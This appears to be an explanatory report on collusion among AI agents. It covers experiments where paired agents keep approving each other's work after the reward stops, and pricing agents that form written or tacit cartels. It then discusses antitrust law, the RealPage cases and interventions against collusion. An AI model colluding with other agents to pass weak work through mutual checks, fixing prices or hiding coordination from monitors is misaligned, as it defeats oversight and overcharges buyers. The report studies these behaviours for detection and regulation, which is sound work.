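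Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had approved each other's work twice, then resumed it several times with one thing changed. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents approved.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
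| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Fine for each violation, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Fine with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, new partner for one agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, new partner for one agent | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, two new agents | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Someone who knew only the agents' current incentives would have poorly predicted the results in the second and third rows. The agents understood that the reward had ended, and some mentioned it in their private reasoning before approving as usual.

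When Cahyono replaced one agent after the reward had stopped, joint approval ended because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still approved in 56 to 99 per cent of its decisions, depending on the model. This suggests that each agent had learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, rather than to follow a convention, which would depend on expecting its partner to do the same.

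If the reward continued, collusion usually came back. In GPT-6 Luna, it formed within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs that paired an experienced agent with a fresh one, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the replacement agent came from another developer. Collusion returned sooner with one experienced agent mainly because only the newcomer still had to learn it from the reward. The experienced agent usually did not convert the newcomer, whereas a committed minority in the naming game can convert the rest. In two of the three models, newcomers approved about as often as they would have beside another fresh agent.

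Cahyono removed the original obstacle by telling the agents that they could send complete evidence, and planted faulty work for them to check. The agents approved only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces. They applied the rule as soon as they could, rather than simply repeating an old answer.

### Where the practice is stored

After the reward was removed, deleting both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, so the collusion was stored in their records, not in their weights. Deleting only part of the record ended it less reliably. Without its past messages, GPT-6 Luna stopped colluding, Gemini colluded in 45 per cent of rounds, and DeepSeek was unaffected. Deleting the agents' private reflections made little difference for any of the three models.

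A further test with five GPT-6 Luna histories suggests how such a practice might fade. After the reward stopped, agents that could remember only the last five rounds colluded in 24 per cent of the next five rounds. They colluded in none of the five after that, when they could no longer remember any rewarded round. Agents with a full memory colluded in 72 per cent of rounds in both periods. To keep colluding without a reward, the agents therefore needed to remember that collusion had once been rewarded.

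Memory can also be stored outside the agents. In a trial run of the metal auction that Agrawal and colleagues designed, Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and messages, but the sellers read the public list of past trades and kept asking the same price. In a pricing game with two sellers, replacing a colluding seller with a fresh agent raised prices, the opposite of what a regulator would want, because fresh agents opened above the monopoly price, near the highest price mentioned in the prompt.

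Both market trials were small, and Cahyono does not count them as tests of persistence, because fresh agents had no competitive price to return to. The main experiment includes only pairs that began to collude within ten rounds, and agents that keep a summary of past events instead of a full transcript may behave differently. Cahyono also cites earlier work in which Q-learners stopped colluding when they met a new rival, so persistence depends on the kind of learner as well as on its memory.

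### Identical agents that change together

The simultaneous defection in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma is a different kind of failure, because nobody had replaced a partner or changed a reward. Anthropic gives no numbers and does not say what triggered the defection. It attributes such failures to low variance, meaning agents with the same model and similar prompts tend to do the same thing in the same situation.

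Suppose ten agents each defect in one round out of 20. If they decide independently, at least one defects in about 40 per cent of rounds, and the chance that all ten defect together is about one in ten trillion. If they all respond to the same cue in the same way, all ten defect together in one round out of 20 and none defects in the rest. Each agent is equally predictable in both cases. Forecasting the group also requires knowing how closely the agents' decisions are linked, which cannot be learned by testing a single agent.

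A gradual change can have the same effect. Ten sellers might each abandon a price floor when their daily sales fall below a certain limit. If their limits range from 21 to 30 bottles, a slow decline in demand makes them leave one by one, and the first departures serve as a warning. If all ten have a limit of 25, sales can fall from 40 to 25 without any reaction, and then all ten abandon the floor on the same day.

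Agents can also exhaust a shared resource in this way. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other means of coordinating. They all began sending requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Sending requests more often helps a single agent only while the others don't do the same.

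Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. That should make simultaneous shifts less likely, though agents from different developers may still react the same way to the same public event.

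## Detection, legal responsibility and the design of agent markets

Buyers who overpay because two pricing agents have learned to match each other may have no legal remedy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It doesn't forbid high prices or a firm independently following a rival's price. Agents that learn a pricing norm only by watching each other's prices have made no agreement, so the harm they cause would be lawful. Legal scholars call this the *liability gap*.

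The gap exists even with simple programs. Schwartz (2026) describes "gullible" pricing algorithms, which copy competitors' prices and which millions of online retailers can set up with a few clicks. These programs can collude without any human agreement or intent. The pricing game from the earlier experiments suggests how. If a rival's program always copies a seller's last price, the seller in effect sets both prices. A patient seller will then charge the monopoly price of 1.92 instead of the competitive 1.47, and the rival's owner may never know why profits rose.

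The argument fails if the agents agreed, if their owners had a duty to prevent the result, or if another law forbids it.

### Agreements that agents write

When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 in Vending-Bench Arena and its two rivals accepted, the three had an ordinary agreement, in writing. The same agreement between human managers would plainly be price fixing. Agents have already reached such agreements in simulations, and an antitrust lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Raises Alarm Bells for Antitrust Regulators* warned that they could reach "actual anti-competitive agreements" at some point in the future.

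It is less clear that such an agreement makes the firms liable. *AI and Interdependent Pricing* argues that civil liability requires intent, which AI probably won't be able to form for the foreseeable future. But a firm can also be at fault for how it set up or supervised its agent. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, of the law firm Linklaters, conclude that companies cannot escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the business could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp takes a similar view in a reply, apparently his own, to a reader of his newsletter. He writes that if collusion between communicating agents is foreseeable, the human operator has a duty to prevent it. He leaves open whether courts should condemn such collusion automatically or weigh its effects case by case.

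The experiments are legally relevant if liability depends on what a firm could have foreseen. A firm that tells its agent only to maximise profit and lets it email competitors would struggle to argue that a cartel was unforeseeable, since Andon Labs has published the results of that setup. But the same tests could help a firm whose model had refused every proposal, as GPT-5.5 did in the Arena. Because a model's behaviour can change with its prompt and its partners, a good test result probably shouldn't excuse a firm from checking what its agent does after deployment.

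### Matching without messages

Antitrust law is harder to apply to agents that collude without communicating. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing law can still apply to them, because the assumptions that justify tolerating tacit collusion among people do not hold for algorithms.

One common reason for tolerating silent coordination is that a court cannot sensibly order a manager to ignore a rival's prices. But it could order a firm to change its agent's instructions, and a plain instruction to avoid collusion worked on Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents. Another reason is that silent coordination often fails by itself. *AI and Interdependent Pricing* argues that AI may help it succeed where it now fails, and bring prices closer to the monopoly level. The experiments support this for some small markets, but in Lee's markets with one seller from each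 of four developers, the sellers earned roughly competitive profits.

European Union law forbids agreements and the wider category of "concerted practices", but it too leaves firms free to adapt independently to their rivals. According to Linklaters, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority stresses in its published research on AI agents how closely competition law and consumer law interact in regulating them. Both are relevant to bargaining agents, since an agent that misleads a customer may cause harm without coordinating with anyone.

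### Laws that name pricing software

Several American rules now address pricing software directly.

| Rule | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price or terms | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, section 340-b(2) | Knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete, for instance by running shared rent software | In force since 15 December 2025 |
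| New York, section 340-b(3) | Landlords knowingly or recklessly setting rents or lease terms on such software's recommendations | Took effect with 340-b(2), but since 29 September 2026 a court order has stopped the attorney general from enforcing it |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Landlords paying for a rent coordinator's services, and coordinators facilitating agreements or parallel pricing | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

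The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) covers any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Two shops whose agents run on the same commercial language model and read each other's public prices might fit this definition, which makes no exception for public data. But using such a method is unlawful only as part of an agreement or with coercion, so a norm that the agents learned silently would still be lawful. The law also does not cover a firm that builds its own pricing tool, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* points out. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* therefore treats the statute as confirming the gap in the law.

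Its change to court procedure may matter more. A complaint now needs only facts that make an agreement plausible, without facts that tend to rule out independent action. Suppose two shops raise the price of the same drink to $2.15 in the same week. Buyers may have other grounds for suspecting an agreement but be unable to rule out coincidence, because the evidence is in the agents' messages. The new rule gives them a better chance of reaching the stage where they can demand those messages.

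California's Law Revision Commission has proposed rules on conduct by a single firm, which would apply even without an agreement between firms. Pillsbury notes that the proposal would have no legal effect unless the legislature enacts it.

New York took a different approach, which covers only rented homes. The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other terms. Subsection 3 treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlords never communicated with each other.

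### The RealPage cases

RealPage, the Texas company whose software prompted many of these laws, recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. The department alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent decreases and aligned competitors' prices. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

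Under its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and it may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina was continuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. By July 2026 four landlord companies had also settled with the department, the latest being Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*.

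Renters had sued separately, beginning in late 2022. In October 2026, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

These settlements do not decide whether the software broke the law. They also concern a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a central party (the hub). The federal settlement targets confidential data and features that align prices. Two independent agents could learn to match each other's public prices without either, so they could follow the settlement's rules on data and still keep prices just as high.

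### Rules that catch too much

Nine years ago, a columnist in Mint feared that the law could not deal with colluding algorithms. The columnist now thinks existing doctrine does reach AI agents and "may reach too far".

A New York case gives this worry some support. RealPage challenged subsection 3 of the state's algorithmic rent-pricing law, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the attorney general from enforcing it. She read the subsection as covering a landlord who hires a consultant to collect public rents, analyse them with software and suggest a price. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the court objected in particular to the subsection's failure to distinguish public from confidential data. The court treated a price recommendation as commercial speech, even when software generates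 it. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026), a law that restricts such speech must reasonably fit its purpose.

The decision is not final, and the court said it was a close call. The order doesn't affect subsection 2 or prevent private lawsuits. On 14 October the attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage had opposed the request by 28 October, according to Monterose (2026), in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

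A law against high prices that agents reach independently would face the same difficulty. Sellers raise prices together when their costs rise, and copies of one language model may also add the same markup by default. A rule against parallel prices would punish both. Requiring proof of retaliation would spare them, but it would also spare agents that keep prices high without retaliating. A legislature therefore has to choose between forbidding the overcharge, which will punish some firms that did nothing to coordinate, and forbidding the behaviour that sustains it, which will miss some harm.

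### What prices and records can reveal

A regulator can collect prices from public websites, but to judge whether they are too high it must estimate the competitive price. That price depends on costs and demand, which firms usually know better. An audit like Tran and Yu's can reveal retaliation, but it requires access to every seller's agent, including that agent's prompt and history.

Private bargaining is harder to monitor. An abstract published by PYMNTS gives the example of agents negotiating over the last seat on a flight. The agents could reach cartel-like outcomes through exchanges that nobody records and that people may be unable to read.

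A single buyer might learn little even from complete records of the agreed prices. Suppose negotiated prices for the same machine vary with a standard deviation of 5, and a cartel raises the average by 1. An investigator would need about 400 deals from before the change and 400 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. A platform or regulator might have that many, but a firm that buys ten machines a year would not. If sellers instead posted a single price, buyers would see the same rise the day it happened, but not what caused it.

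The agents' written reasoning is not a sufficient substitute. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found across nine language models that an agent can reason accurately and openly while keeping prices above the competitive level. Preserving the messages between agents would help a court more than preserving the reasoning alone, because a proposal and an acceptance can form an agreement whatever either agent privately reasoned.

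### Three interventions in the pricing game

Garra tested ways to lower prices without having to prove collusion first. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents played the pricing game with either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt, with seven runs per prompt in each condition.

The simplest intervention added a warning to the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. Another deducted expected damages from each agent's profit:

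reported profit = profit − φX

Here X is the firm's accumulated overcharge, and φ is the chance of detection, which increases as the average price rises from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. With an accumulated overcharge of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the agent would lose 2 that round. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the formula. The last intervention added a third seller that set random prices centred on 1.47. Adding this seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, so the indices in the last row use a different scale.

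| Intervention | Price, profit prompt | Price index | Runs above competitive price | Price, undercutting prompt | Price index | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 | 2 of 7 |
| Random seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

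The warning more than halved the index for agents with the profit prompt, but six of their seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price rose slightly. Seven runs are too few to tell whether the warning made those agents more timid or the rise was chance. Garra also reports that the gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant after the warning, but the index still differed by 0.29, and a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance in an experiment this small.

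Expected damages worked better. In the last 50 rounds, agents with the profit prompt charged only 2.5 per cent above the competitive price and lost 4.7 per cent of their profit to the penalty. They gave no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator, so the penalty seems to have worked through its effect on the profits they saw. Garra based the penalty on a model by Joseph Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on. A fixed fine does not change that price, because a cartel that pays the same fine at, say, 1.60 and 1.92 has no reason to choose the lower price.

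California's new penalties partly have this property. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, a companion law to AB 325 raised the maximum criminal fine for a corporation to $6 million or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater. The maximum fine therefore rises with the gain for a cartel that gained more than $3 million.

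Real damages would still be a much weaker signal to an agent than the penalty in Garra's simulation. The simulation used the exact competitive price and charged the penalty in the same round as the high price. The renters' lawsuits took almost four years to settle, by which time an agent that sees only its last 100 prices could not connect the cost with what it had charged. The simulated penalty also applied to any high price, whatever its cause, so using it in a real market would amount to regulating prices and could punish firms that had not coordinated.

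Adding the random seller lowered prices most. The price charged by agents with the profit prompt fell by 0.40, while the competitive price fell by only 0.09, so the drop in the competitive price cannot explain the whole effect. Garra acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate disrupted coordination from ordinary competitive pressure. Prices below the competitive level may also not be a sensible target.

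Neither adding a seller nor pricing at random reliably has this effect. Prices rose when Keppo and colleagues added a third copy of the same agent, and the random seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market kept prices high. Garra's seller probably helped because its prices centred on the competitive level and it never learned to follow its rivals. A regulator copying it would have to run a real business with goods to sell.

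### Records, channels and mixed models

A register of who deployed which agent, with its model and prompt, would help investigators trace a price agreement to the firms behind it. It could also show that several competitors had bought the same pricing tool. No experiment covered here has tested whether a register reduces collusion. In the Arena, agents formed cartels even under pseudonyms. Publishing agents' identities might help a cartel, because its members could recognise a cheater and refuse to deal with it later. A confidential register, open to investigators but not to rivals, would avoid this and should do little to hinder useful cooperation.

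Researchers have partly tested limits on private channels. The sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' auction coordinated less when they couldn't exchange messages, but Anthropic's agents still matched each other's prices after losing their private channel. Prompers and colleagues also warn that rivals might coordinate through instructions hidden in digital content, which closing private channels may not prevent.

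Such limits would hinder useful communication if they applied to every agent. Buyers and sellers need to talk to trade, and the coding agents that shared one machine used private messages to arrange their turns. A narrower rule could stop competing sellers from discussing prices but allow their other messages. But a competitor can also be a supplier, as Opus 5 was in the Arena, so someone would have to read the messages to tell ordinary wholesale terms from price fixing.

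Another option is to require a person to approve each deal. The lawyer quoted by PYMNTS expects this to reduce some of the risk, and gives the example of a diner who confirms an order before the agent places it. A pricing manager would have more trouble judging what to approve, because a recommendation to charge $2.15 looks the same whether it came from a cost estimate or a promise to a rival. Approval would be more useful if the manager also saw the messages that led to the price, but a manager who approved the price after seeing them would find it harder to deny responsibility.

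Lee and, separately, Keppo and colleagues tested markets with mixed models and found that the effect of variety on prices depended on which agents shared the market. Neither study therefore supports requiring variety as a general remedy. Such a requirement could also make useful cooperation harder. If different models have different standards of fairness, more deals could fail in ordinary trade.
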